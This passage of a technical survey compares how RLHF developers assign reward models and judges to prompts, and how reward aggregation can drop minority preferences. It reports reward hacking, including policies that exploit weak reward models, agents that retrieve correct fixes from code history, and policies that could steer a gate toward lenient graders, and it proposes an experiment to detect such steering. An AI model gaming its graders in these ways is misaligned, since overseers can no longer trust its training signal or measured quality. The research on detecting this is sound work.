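No published experiment appears to have tested whether a policy learns to steer a reward gate. Testing this would require few additions to the proxy-and-gold design. A developer could train four reward models on separate data and give one a known weakness, such as scoring lists too highly. The developer would then use labelled pairs to train a gate that takes responses as input, and freeze it so that the policy could influence it only through those responses. The gold reward should come from people, or from a model that shares no training data with the four reward models.

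The key comparison is between two runs. In one, the gate picks a reward model to score each response. In the other, the developer shuffles the gate's picks among responses to the same prompt before scoring. Shuffling doesn't change how often each reward model is used for a prompt, but a response no longer determines which one scores it. If, over several runs of each kind, the gold reward peaks and falls earlier without shuffling, steering is the likely cause. Further runs with a gate that reads only the prompt, and with the mean of all four reward models, would show whether simpler designs avoid the problem.

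The developer should also run all four reward models on a small sample of responses throughout training, put their scores on a common scale, and subtract the average of the four from the chosen model's score. This gap would stay near zero if the choice had nothing to do with leniency, and approach 1.03 standard deviations if the policy fully controlled the choice among models with independent errors. The gap can also rise without steering, because a gate may correctly send good responses to the model that detects their quality. To check for steering, the developer could edit the suspected trigger out of some responses, for instance by turning lists into plain sentences with the same content. If the gate then switches to a stricter reward model although the gold reward stays the same, the policy has been using format to influence which model scores its responses.

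## How developers say they assign graders to inputs

Developers' technical reports on large training runs describe simpler arrangements than LASeR or BayesianRouter. In the runs covered here, people decided in advance which grader (a program, a reward model or a language model acting as a judge) would score each kind of prompt, and none of the reported assignments relies on a learned gate. Developers choose what to publish, though, so some large runs may use learned gates that go unreported.

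Often the grader comes with the prompt. *RLVE* (2025), which covers training on generated problems such as Sudoku puzzles, defines a training environment as a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a program that checks the answers. Every Sudoku prompt therefore has a Sudoku checker, and no gate is needed to choose one. In the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), the reward for a response is likewise the score from "the corresponding verifier". For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on 21 such environments at once, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. Training on a single environment made the policy much worse on other benchmarks.

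### Meta's mixture of judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta assigned graders by task category in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). Like the developers of ArmoRM, they objected to using the same weights for every prompt. They sorted prompts into five non-overlapping categories: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and harmful intent. Developers can sort the prompts when they collect the data, or have a language model do it using written definitions.

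One reward model for helpfulness covers the first three categories, and the other two each have their own reward model. Every category also has judges that pass or fail a response. Some judges are programs, which compare mathematics answers with the known answer, run tests on code, and check more than 30 kinds of precise instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models, which check for factual errors, unsafe content and needless refusals.

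Leaving aside a term that limits how far the policy drifts, one version of the method uses this reward:

R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ)) if y passes every judge for its category, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the category's reward model and ȳ is a baseline response to the same prompt. Suppose a wrong answer to a mathematics problem scores 2 above the baseline and a correct one scores 1 below it. The reward model alone would give them 0.88 and 0.27, but adding the judge reduces the wrong answer's score to 0 and leaves the correct one's unchanged. Unlike in a weighted sum, a high score from the reward model can't make up for a failed check.

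The experiments started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. The comparison run used PPO with a single reward model trained on all the preference data. CRPG is the version described above, and CRRAFT trains only on the best-scoring response that passes the judges. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Starting policy | PPO, one reward model | CRPG | CRRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat and reasoning) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | **36.8** |
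| MATH | 44 | 46 | **48** | 47 |
| MBPP (coding), no examples in the prompt | 51 | 0.2 | **63** | 57 |
| MBPP, four examples in the prompt | 57 | **62** | **62** | 58 |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples | 15 | 0.6 | **76** | 70 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | **71** | 68 |
| Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 | **2** |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | **4** | 12 |

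Xu, Helenowski and colleagues call the near-zero coding scores under PPO severe reward hacking. But the same policy scored 62% on MBPP, as high as any other version, when the prompt contained four examples, so it could still program. It had probably stopped writing answers in the format the test requires, as some of the policies in *RLAR* did on GSM8K.

The judges seem to have prevented this. When the researchers removed all the judges from CRPG but kept everything else, including the separate reward models, the coding scores without examples again fell sharply after about 180 training steps. Choosing a reward model by category was therefore not enough to prevent the drop. It is unclear how much it helped, if at all, because the PPO run used for comparison also had a different training algorithm and settings.

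Separating the categories did not remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness either. CRPG had the fewest needless refusals of any version but the most unsafe responses. A third version, CODPO, had the reverse, with 1% unsafe responses and 24% needless refusals.

The published assignment also, oddly, sends similar prompts to different reward models. Prompts from LMSys-55k, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, go to the helpfulness reward model. Prompts from LMSys-1M, a larger collection of similar conversations, go to the engagement reward model, which predicts whether users will like a response. If two people asked nearly the same question, training could reward helpfulness in one case and likeability in the other, depending on which dataset each question was in.

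### Five later training runs

DeepSeek chose graders by type of task, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Rules checked mathematics answers, and tests checked code. A reward model compared free-form answers with a known answer and judged tasks with no known answer, such as creative writing. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate.

Later developers made similar divisions. The table draws on Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K2, StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), and two reports from June 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

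| Model | Graded by programs | Graded by models | What decides the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Instruction following, format | A language model where there is a reference answer; otherwise a reward model trained on human preferences | Kind of task, and whether a reference answer exists |
| Kimi K2 | Mathematics, competition coding | Tasks such as research reports, which the policy judges itself | Whether a program can verify the answer |
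| Step 3.5 Flash | Logic, instruction following, code | A verifier for science and mathematics; a reward model that compares responses for the rest | Kind of task |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks that are easy to verify | The policy itself, using rubrics, for tasks that are hard to verify | How easy the task is to verify |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Software repair, competition coding, resistance to planted instructions, some instruction following | A language model for other instructions; a reward model for chat | The prompt's environment |

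Where both kinds of grader are possible, a model is sometimes a better choice than a program. StepFun found that a model-based verifier for science and mathematics gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard answer-checking program. One likely reason, which Alibaba gives in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, is that strict rules can reject correct answers written in an unexpected way.

*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write long research answers. Each question has its own rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, and a judge model gives the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. If three criteria have weights of 2, 1 and 1 and the response gets 1, 0.5 and 0 on them, its total is 2.5 out of a possible 4.

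DeepSeek and Moonshot have the policy itself apply the rubrics. Every training step therefore changes the judge, even though the rule that sends research reports to it stays fixed. DeepSeek trains DeepSeek-V4 to judge and answer at the same time, and describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but does not report how often they are wrong. A policy that grades itself is an extreme case of the shared origin that worried Nguyen and colleagues in LASeR, because anything false the policy has learned may affect both its answer and the grade.

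NVIDIA's developers saw larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model used for chat, particularly when that model was smaller than the policy. So they built the reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra on an early version of Ultra and trained it separately. It can also judge responses by principles that the developers write, so they can change what it rewards without retraining it.

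### Teachers as graders

Both DeepSeek and NVIDIA added a stage in which other language models do the grading. They trained more than ten specialised versions of the model, called teachers, in areas such as mathematics, coding and web search. The final policy then writes responses, and a teacher scores each token. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the score for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

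If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.25, the score is +0.69 if the teacher would have given it 0.5 and −0.92 if the teacher would have given it 0.1.

NVIDIA's method assigns each prompt a teacher according to the dataset the prompt comes from. If no specialised teacher exists, an earlier version of the policy serves as the teacher, whereas Quan's gate would have to send a prompt that fits no speciality to an unsuitable teacher. DeepSeek writes its objective as a weighted sum over all the teachers but sorts training samples "by teacher index", which suggests that each sample has one assigned teacher.

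NVIDIA also found that a teacher with the right speciality can still be a poor grader. Some teachers had learned from different example answers than the policy, so the policy's responses were unfamiliar to them. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the policy scored 31.0 before this stage and the teacher scored 51.0. Training with the teacher's scores raised the policy only to 33.0. When the developers first trained the policy briefly on examples from the teacher's data, it reached 44.4. The prompts were labelled correctly in both runs, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

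### Written rules compared with learned gates

The main advantage of a written rule is that outsiders can find faults in it. Meta's researchers published their assignment, so readers can see its odd treatment of the two chatbot datasets. Readers can also examine NVIDIA's test for planted instructions, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent fails if it uses the tool and arguments the attacker chose. They can ask whether an agent that used the tool with slightly different arguments would pass. To find such gaps in a learned gate, outsiders would have to run many inputs through it.

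The policy's training loss and responses cannot change a label fixed before training, but some written rules for assigning graders depend on the response. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a fast judge scores every response and passes only those it is unsure about to a stronger judge. A policy could learn to avoid the stronger judge, as it could in the uncertainty-based system of Xu, Lu and colleagues.

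A grader can suit the input and still be flawed. Hidden tests are an obvious choice for grading software repairs, but NVIDIA had to stop its agents from finding the correct fix in the code's later history. It deleted that history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

Inputs that fit more than one category are harder for a rule based on categories to handle. Suppose someone asks for a program that secretly tracks a partner's phone. If Meta's sorting puts the prompt under coding, tests check whether the program works and the helpfulness reward model scores it, but the safety judge doesn't evaluate it. A rubric can reduce this problem by listing criteria for both function and safety, but its writer has to anticipate the danger. When a language model sorts the prompts, people also can't easily predict how the model will apply the category definitions, even though they can read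 them.

Developers argue for learned gates because they don't know in advance which reward model will suit a task. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reward model's performance on one task may not carry over to another, and that a high leaderboard rank isn't enough to show which model suits a given task. Zephyr led the leaderboard, but Qwen did slightly better in their reasoning experiments. *JudgeBlender* (2024), on judging the relevance of search results, also found that no single judge was best in all settings, although it used only one dataset. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* makes a related case for learning how to combine judges, because individual language-model judges are hard to calibrate and sensitive to rubric wording.

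Choosing by hand also takes more work as the pool grows. Testing four reward models on five categories requires 20 measurements. Testing the 50 reward models in *RLAR*'s selection test on the 21 environments of *Nemotron 3 Super* would require 1,050, and the results could go out of date as the policy changes. A gate that learns during training avoids this work, but only if its training signal predicts accuracy well.

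The few direct comparisons don't clearly favour either approach. On *RewardBench 2*, BayesianRouter's gate beat a domain's best reward model only on factuality. A rule that sent each domain to its best reward model would have done at least as well on the other four, but writing that rule would have required knowing the results beforehand. In *RLAR*, choosing a reward for each input produced a better policy than a fixed rule based on task type.

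Developers could also combine a learned gate with written rules. LASeR's gate worked about as well when Nguyen and colleagues froze it before training a new policy. A developer could freeze a gate in the same way and record which reward model it picks for each kind of prompt. Someone would then have to decide which of those choices are sensible enough to turn into a written rule.

### What the reports leave out

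NVIDIA measured the gates inside Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixture-of-experts layers. In the first such layer, a measure of the busiest expert's overload rose from 4.8 to about 12 during pretraining, out of a possible 23. Neither NVIDIA nor DeepSeek gives comparable figures for its graders, such as the share of training prompts that each one scored.

When a label fixes the grader, the number of prompts in each dataset roughly indicates each grader's share of the prompts, and *Olmo 3* reports these counts. But a grader's share of the prompts can differ from its influence on the policy. DeepSeek and NVIDIA train with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. If 16 responses to a coding prompt all pass the tests, their scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. A grader that scores a third of the prompts could therefore have almost no effect if the policy nearly always passes.

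DeepSeek states that a teacher's weight typically depends on its relative importance, but doesn't list the weights or explain how it judges importance. Neither company says who approved the assignment of graders or whether anyone outside the development team could object to it. Neither reports how often its graders make mistakes when judging for different groups of people. Measuring this would require separate audits by group.

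Reports differ most in how much they reveal about whose preferences trained a grader. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA names three sources of training data for its chat reward model: the HelpSteer3 comparisons, a subset of a public collection of votes on chatbot responses, and synthetic safety examples. Readers can look up who supplied the first two. NVIDIA's model cards for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 list the labelling method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

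## Studies of people who disagree, and whose preferences a gate can lose

Developers' reports leave out error rates by group, and overall accuracy can't replace them. Suppose 90% of the people comparing two responses to a certain kind of prompt prefer response A, and 10% prefer response B. The pool contains one reward model for each group. The majority's model scores A 4 points above B, and the minority's scores B 4 points above A. The gate receives the prompt but no information about the person.

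### Ninety labels against ten

Under soft routing, with a weight of g on the majority's model, A's combined lead is 4g − 4(1 − g) = 8g − 4. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is 0.9, which requires a lead of ln 9 ≈ 2.197, so the gate settles at g ≈ 0.775. The minority's model keeps 22.5% of the weight, more than twice the group's share of the labels, but the combined score always favors A. A stronger preference wouldn't help the minority. If its model scored B 40 points above A instead of 4, the gate would cut that model's weight to 4.1%, and A would still lead by 2.197.

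Under hard routing, a gate that learns to match labels always picks the majority's model. It is right for everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority, which makes it 90% accurate overall. Picking the minority's model at random a tenth of the time would lower accuracy to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so training removes such random picks. A clue in the prompt could change the choice only if it were more than nine times as common among the minority's prompts as among the majority's. For the same reason, rare labels disappeared from the predictions of gates that choose between language models.

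The 22.5% has no effect on the policy in online DPO, which passes on only the winner. In reinforcement learning, the size of the lead also affects the policy. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities for A and B, and the penalty weight β is 1. With the minority's model in place, A leads by 2.197 and training leaves B with a probability of 10%. If that model is removed, A leads by 4 and B's probability falls to 1.8%. With a β of 0.1, B would appear in about three of every ten billion responses even if the minority's model were kept.

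### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the criterion a developer asked annotators to apply. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant.

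They also proved what a single reward model learns from such data. It ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

BC(a) = average over the responses b of the probability that a random judge prefers a to b

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are only two responses, but with three or more it can depend on how annotators rank a response that nobody wants. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, A, C. A wins 80% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so A scores highest. If the 40% pretend to like C better than A, A's average falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so B scores highest even though most annotators prefer A to both alternatives.

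*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. A minority can gain from misreporting, but only if it is large enough and knows which responses are competing with the one it prefers.

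*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a policy trained with DPO also follows the Borda count, and that no method can recover users' average reward from anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the resulting loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that the trained policy delivers. In the Pell Grant example, suppose 80% of users gain 1 from other content and 20% gain 10 from information about the grant. Including the grant gives an average benefit of 2 and leaving it out gives 0.8, so a policy that leaves it out has a ratio of 2.5. Users would make the same comparisons if the 20% gained only 1.

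Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one number. They tested it on data that mixed two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which one applied. The ranges widened where the criteria conflicted. Penalizing responses with wide ranges also made the model much less likely to rank harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) above harmless ones. A gate could use such ranges to flag contested inputs, though a wide range doesn't identify who disagrees.

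### MaxMin-RLHF: serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived a minimum for how badly a single reward model must fit a group:

distance from the group's own reward function ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the population, and D limits the size of the features from which the reward is computed. ε is positive if the group's preferences lie further from some other group's than anyone else's do. With ε and D fixed, cutting a group's share from 50% to 10% raises the minimum by a factor of 1.8. Another theorem uses this misfit to derive a minimum loss for the group after the policy is trained. Both results assume rewards that are linear in the features. They give no bound for a group whose views lie between those of others, because its ε is not positive.

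The proposed remedy has two stages. An algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains that person's choices, refits each model to its annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. The policy then trains on

max over policies of the lowest group's average reward, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model

At each step, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and trains the policy on that model. This amounts to hard routing by a written rule. Like taking the minimum over an ensemble, it works only if the reward models' scores share a zero point.

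Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the model ranked correctly. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average weighted by group size.

| Majority : minority | Majority | Minority | Plain average | Weighted by group size |
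|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences less accurately than guessing would. A developer whose test set had the same proportions would miss this, because overall accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups.

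They also trained seven-billion-parameter policies on three such pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the starting model's on 50 prompts. For the minority group, policies trained with the worst-off rule won 57.2% of comparisons on average, against 45.4% for those trained with a single reward model on data skewed ten to one. The majority group did no worse. However, the worst-off rule's reward models appear to have been trained on equal amounts of data from both groups. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal amounts, which gave a win rate of 52.9%. Balancing the data therefore accounts for well over half of the improvement.

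In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, and the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this experiment didn't test groups with incompatible preferences.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, replied that the method works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. They estimate that a minority needs roughly a 20% share before it does about as well as the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A model trained on 100 of 10,000 comparisons would have about ten times the error of one trained on all of them. Their alternative learns a set of shared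 traits from everyone's comparisons, then a few weights for each group.

When the minority made up 1% of the film-review data, its average score was 0.687 with shared traits and 0.590 with the original method, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics, shared traits helped at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, but the original method did better at 15% and 20%. The film-review test suits shared traits because both groups valued short reviews to some extent. If only the minority cares about a trait, the majority's comparisons contain little information about it.

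*APPA* (2026) argues against always serving the worst-off group, since doing so can lower overall alignment. It tracks how well the policy has served each group so far and gradually adjusts the groups' weights. In most of its tests, both the average and the worst-off group improved. All of these methods train a single policy for everybody, so they can find compromises but can't give two people opposite answers to the same prompt.

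### Gates that take account of the person

A person's choices provide evidence, missing from the prompt, of which group they belong to. In the 90/10 case, each group's reward model gives the response that group prefers a probability of 98.2%. If a stranger chooses B once, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 10% to 86%, and a second choice of B raises it to 99.7%.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation during training. It combines several policies, or experts, each with its own implied reward, and estimates which expert best accounts for the label on each comparison. Mix-DPO gives each expert a fixed weight, the average of those estimates, while MoE-DPO trains a gate to predict them from the prompt. In the 90/10 case, either method would give the minority's expert a weight of about 8.5%, close to the group's true share. But a new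 prompt has no label, so the gate can't distinguish minority users from the rest.

MoE-DPO's gate can also take in data about the user, but the experiments didn't test this. The "user groups" were two tasks in which the small language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews or book reviews. Compared with ordinary DPO, a learned gate raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.603 to 0.639 on films and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. In the Mix-DPO test, three experts were meant to specialise in sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Their average weights on the matching data started at 0.33 and changed only slightly, ending between 0.31 and 0.35, and informativeness was lower than with ordinary DPO.

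MiCRo relies on the user's stated wishes, so it can serve a user with unusual wishes who belongs to no known group, provided that one of the learned reward functions happens to fit. Its theory, like that of MaxMin-RLHF, sets a minimum error for a single reward model, but assumes that every group supplies at least a share ρ of the judges for every prompt. This minimum shrinks in proportion to ρ, so the theorem is of little use for very small groups. In Shen and colleagues' tests on nine qualities, such as scientific rigour and humour, MiCRo averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for a single reward model. When both were trained on a much larger, separate collection of comparisons, the figures were 81.1% and 80.0%.

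In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained MiCRo on questions and answers from an online forum and measured how evenly its gate spread weight across the reward functions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. MiCRo scored 1.000, and its reward functions behaved much alike, so the gate was barely selecting among them. The researchers then added training terms that favour concentrated weights for each prompt, balanced use overall, and reward functions that differ from one another. The evenness score fell to 0.157, and each reward function came to specialise in a subject such as cooking or fiction.

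The specialised version was 2 to 3 points less accurate on ordinary comparisons but adapted much better. After 50 examples of a new preference, its accuracy on that preference rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the same design without the added terms. However, it had specialised by subject rather than by group of people, so two people who disagree about the same recipe would still get the same weights. *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns from conflicting judgments of recorded behaviour, has the same limit because its gate takes the behaviour as input, not the annotator. ArmoRM's 19 objectives also represent qualities of a response rather than people.

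Other recent methods do use information about the person. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model for each country, which requires knowing the group. It drops the comparisons where the country's annotators agree with a general reward model, so training concentrates on the differences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a user's reward from that user's choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into clusters to serve newcomers who have given little feedback. Clustering may merge a small group into a similar, larger one, and a newcomer from the small group would then be assigned the larger group's preferences.

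### Finding personal preferences in real data

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested how much a person's past choices help with real disagreements. They split each user's reward into a shared part and a personal part, then measured what the personal part added. The data came from PRISM, a study of 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English.

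The personal part added nothing measurable. Removing it changed accuracy on Community Alignment by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise, and had almost no effect on PRISM. For people the model had never seen, fitting a personal part to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it to as many as 50 choices never beat the shared part alone. The shared part raised accuracy on Community Alignment to about 67%, from 64% for the starting reward model.

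The method can find personal differences when they are strong. In artificial data with planted preferences, a user's own reward predicted choices 40 points better than another user's did. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model represents differently. An average over users can also hide gains in a small group. If 5% of users gained two points each, the average would rise by only 0.1 points. Reward models for whole groups might work where personal ones fail, because they pool many people's choices.

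LoRe, a personalised method that Eldagla and colleagues used for comparison, scored 3.2 points below the reward model it started from. Previously published figures for LoRe were higher, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the released data preparation had affected those figures.

If the shared reward gets a third of choices wrong, some of those errors may come from lasting disagreement and others from people who would answer differently the next day. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous A-or-B labels can't separate the two, however many are collected. In the 90/10 case, two labels from different people conflict 18% of the time. This would happen if a tenth of the population always preferred B, but also if everyone preferred A and chose B by mistake one time in ten. A shared reward that favors A would consistently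 fail a group of people only in the first case.

Asking the same people twice settles it:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (conflict rate between different people − conflict rate within the same person)

The formula gives 2 × (0.18 − 0) = 0.36 for a stable split and 2 × (0.18 − 0.18) = 0 for random mistakes. It assumes that only a person's fixed views link their two answers, so remembering the first answer would make disagreement look more stable than it is. Saravanan and colleagues also show that annotators need an option to abstain, because a forced choice hides ties and refusals. They tested all of this only on artificial data.

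### Choosing the panel openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a developer decides whose judgment counts by allotting seats on a jury to annotators with stated characteristics. A model predicts how each annotator would judge a new input. The system then repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted verdicts, and reports the median of those averages.

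Someone who objects to the outcome can see how the jury seats are allocated and argue for a different allocation, which is hardly possible with the weights of a learned gate. But an open allocation doesn't guarantee a different result. In the 90/10 case, giving the minority three seats on a jury of 12 would still produce A every time, and B would need seven seats to win. The predictions also depend on having enough labels from people in the group, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no later weighting can recover a perspective that the components lack.

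The table compares how these methods find out whom they are serving.

| Method | Group known or inferred? | Needs examples from the user? | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Inferred from annotators' choices | No; one policy serves everyone | Favoured if worst off, but need roughly 20% of the data |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Known | No; one policy serves everyone | Helped at 1% of the data if they share traits with others |
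| Country-specific reward models | Known | No | Served if they have enough comparisons of their own |
| Mix-DPO | Neither; weights are fixed | No | Weight close to their share, so usually outvoted |
| MoE-DPO | Inferred from the prompt; user data optional | No | Untested |
| MiCRo | Neither; the user states wishes | No, but training needs about 50 per quality | Served if a learned reward function fits the wish |
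| Reward Basis Decomposition | Inferred for each person | Yes | No measurable gain on real data |
| Jury learning | Known for annotators | No | Depends on the seats they get |

### Whose views reward models reflect

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with survey answers from 60 US demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they came to each group's answers.

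On questions drawn from PRISM, the models' overall closeness scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 out of 1. But the order of groups from closest to furthest tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and near zero for citizenship (0.05). The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Describing a target group in the prompt did not correct the bias.

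A gate that chose among these seven models would therefore have little chance of serving the groups at the bottom of the ranking. The reason for the ranking is less clear. A model whose scores barely differ produces nearly even percentages, which will resemble those of any divided group and differ most from those of a group with firm, shared opinions. This could explain part of the pattern, even if the models don't score any group's views higher. The models also date from around 2023, so an audit of current ones might find a different order.

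*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predict the scores that reward models give to images. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models mispredict minority annotators even where they predict the majority well.

### When the majority should win

Outvoting a minority is often right. If response A correctly states a safe dose of a drug and a tenth of annotators mistakenly prefer response B, the gate should choose A every time. Giving those annotators a tenth of the decisions would mislabel one such pair in ten. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should set non-negotiable minimum standards before they accommodate different values, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people have.

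It is hard to decide which prompts the floor covers. Asking people twice can't settle this, because a false belief can be as stable as a moral conviction. Many prompts also mix questions of fact and preference. A drug's safe dose has one right answer, but patients can reasonably differ over how bluntly they want to hear about the risks. With separate reward models for facts and tone, a majority could decide the facts without also deciding the tone.

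Shen and colleagues warn that MiCRo's reward functions may learn harmful preferences, and suggest switching off any that gives unusually high scores to responses rejected in safety datasets. This would catch a reward function that favours dangerous advice, but it could also remove one that reflects a minority's reasonable view of what counts as offensive, because the datasets record their own annotators' judgments.

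The 90/10 case shows the downside of each rule when people have real differences of taste or value. The table assumes that every person wants the response their group prefers.

| Rule | Majority served | Minority served | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the majority's reward model | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Draw a reward model in proportion to group size | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Maximise the worst-off group's average reward | 50% | 50% | 50% |
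| Use the reward model of the person asking | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row follows from the symmetry of the scores. Every shift towards A helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the worst-off group does best when the policy writes A and B equally often. That lowers overall satisfaction by 40 points to help a tenth of the people. The loss would be much smaller if a third response suited both groups fairly well. Sampling in proportion still produces B some of the time, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recommends this kind of sampling for preserving variety, such as in creative work. But people receive B at random, so most of those who get it belong to the majority.

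Guaranteeing every group some weight may not change any outcome, since the minority's model already had 22.5% in the soft-routing case and changed no winner. Even small guarantees can exceed the available weight, as a floor of 2% for each of the 60 groups in Elle's survey data would total 120%. Groups with a guarantee would have the same reason to exaggerate as the annotators who pretended to prefer C, and small groups would need many more labels before their reward models became reliable. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that no design can maximise representativeness, tractability and robustness together.

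### An audit for exclusion

To find out whether a gate excludes a group, a developer needs two measurements that ordinary benchmarks don't provide. One is the error rate for each group on contested inputs, and the other is how often removing a reward model changes the winner. An audit could go as follows:

1. Collect pairs of responses from the policy at several points in training. Recruit enough annotators from each group to judge the same pairs, and allow them to state no preference.
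2. Ask some annotators about the same pairs again some weeks later. Call a pair contested if the groups prefer different responses and the repeated answers show that the difference lasts.
3. Set aside pairs that have one right answer under a written standard, and publish the standard.
4. Run the gate and its reward models on the contested pairs. A group's error is the share of pairs on which the winner is the response that the group rejects.
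5. Remove one reward model at a time, let the gate choose among the rest or rescale their weights, and count the winners that change.

Suppose again that a gate uses two reward models equally often but sends all 20 disputed prompts to the majority's model. On those prompts, the minority's error is 100% and the majority's is 0%. If the gate sent five of them to the minority's model, the errors would be 75% and 25%, and removing that model would change five winners instead of none. When everyone gets the same answer, the two groups' errors on these prompts always add up to 100%. Only a system that adapts its answers to the person can lower both, and the developer would then score each group on the answers its own members receive.

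The developer has to read the two measurements together. If the error is high and removing the group's reward model changes no winners, the group is excluded. If the error is high but removing the model changes many winners, the model affects the outcome without representing its group, perhaps because it learned from too few comparisons. If the error is low and no winners change, another reward model may already cover the group's views. Removing only one of two similar models can also understate its influence, because the other remains, so the developer should remove them both singly and together.

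Annotation is the main expense. Estimating a group's error to within five percentage points takes about 385 contested pairs, so if one pair in five is contested, the group's annotators have to judge more than 1,900 pairs. Removing a reward model after training costs little by comparison, but it measures only the effect on responses the policy already writes. When the policy trains by reinforcement learning, the developer should also record how much each removal changes the winner's lead, and ideally retrain a small policy without the reward model to see whether the group's preferred responses become rarer.
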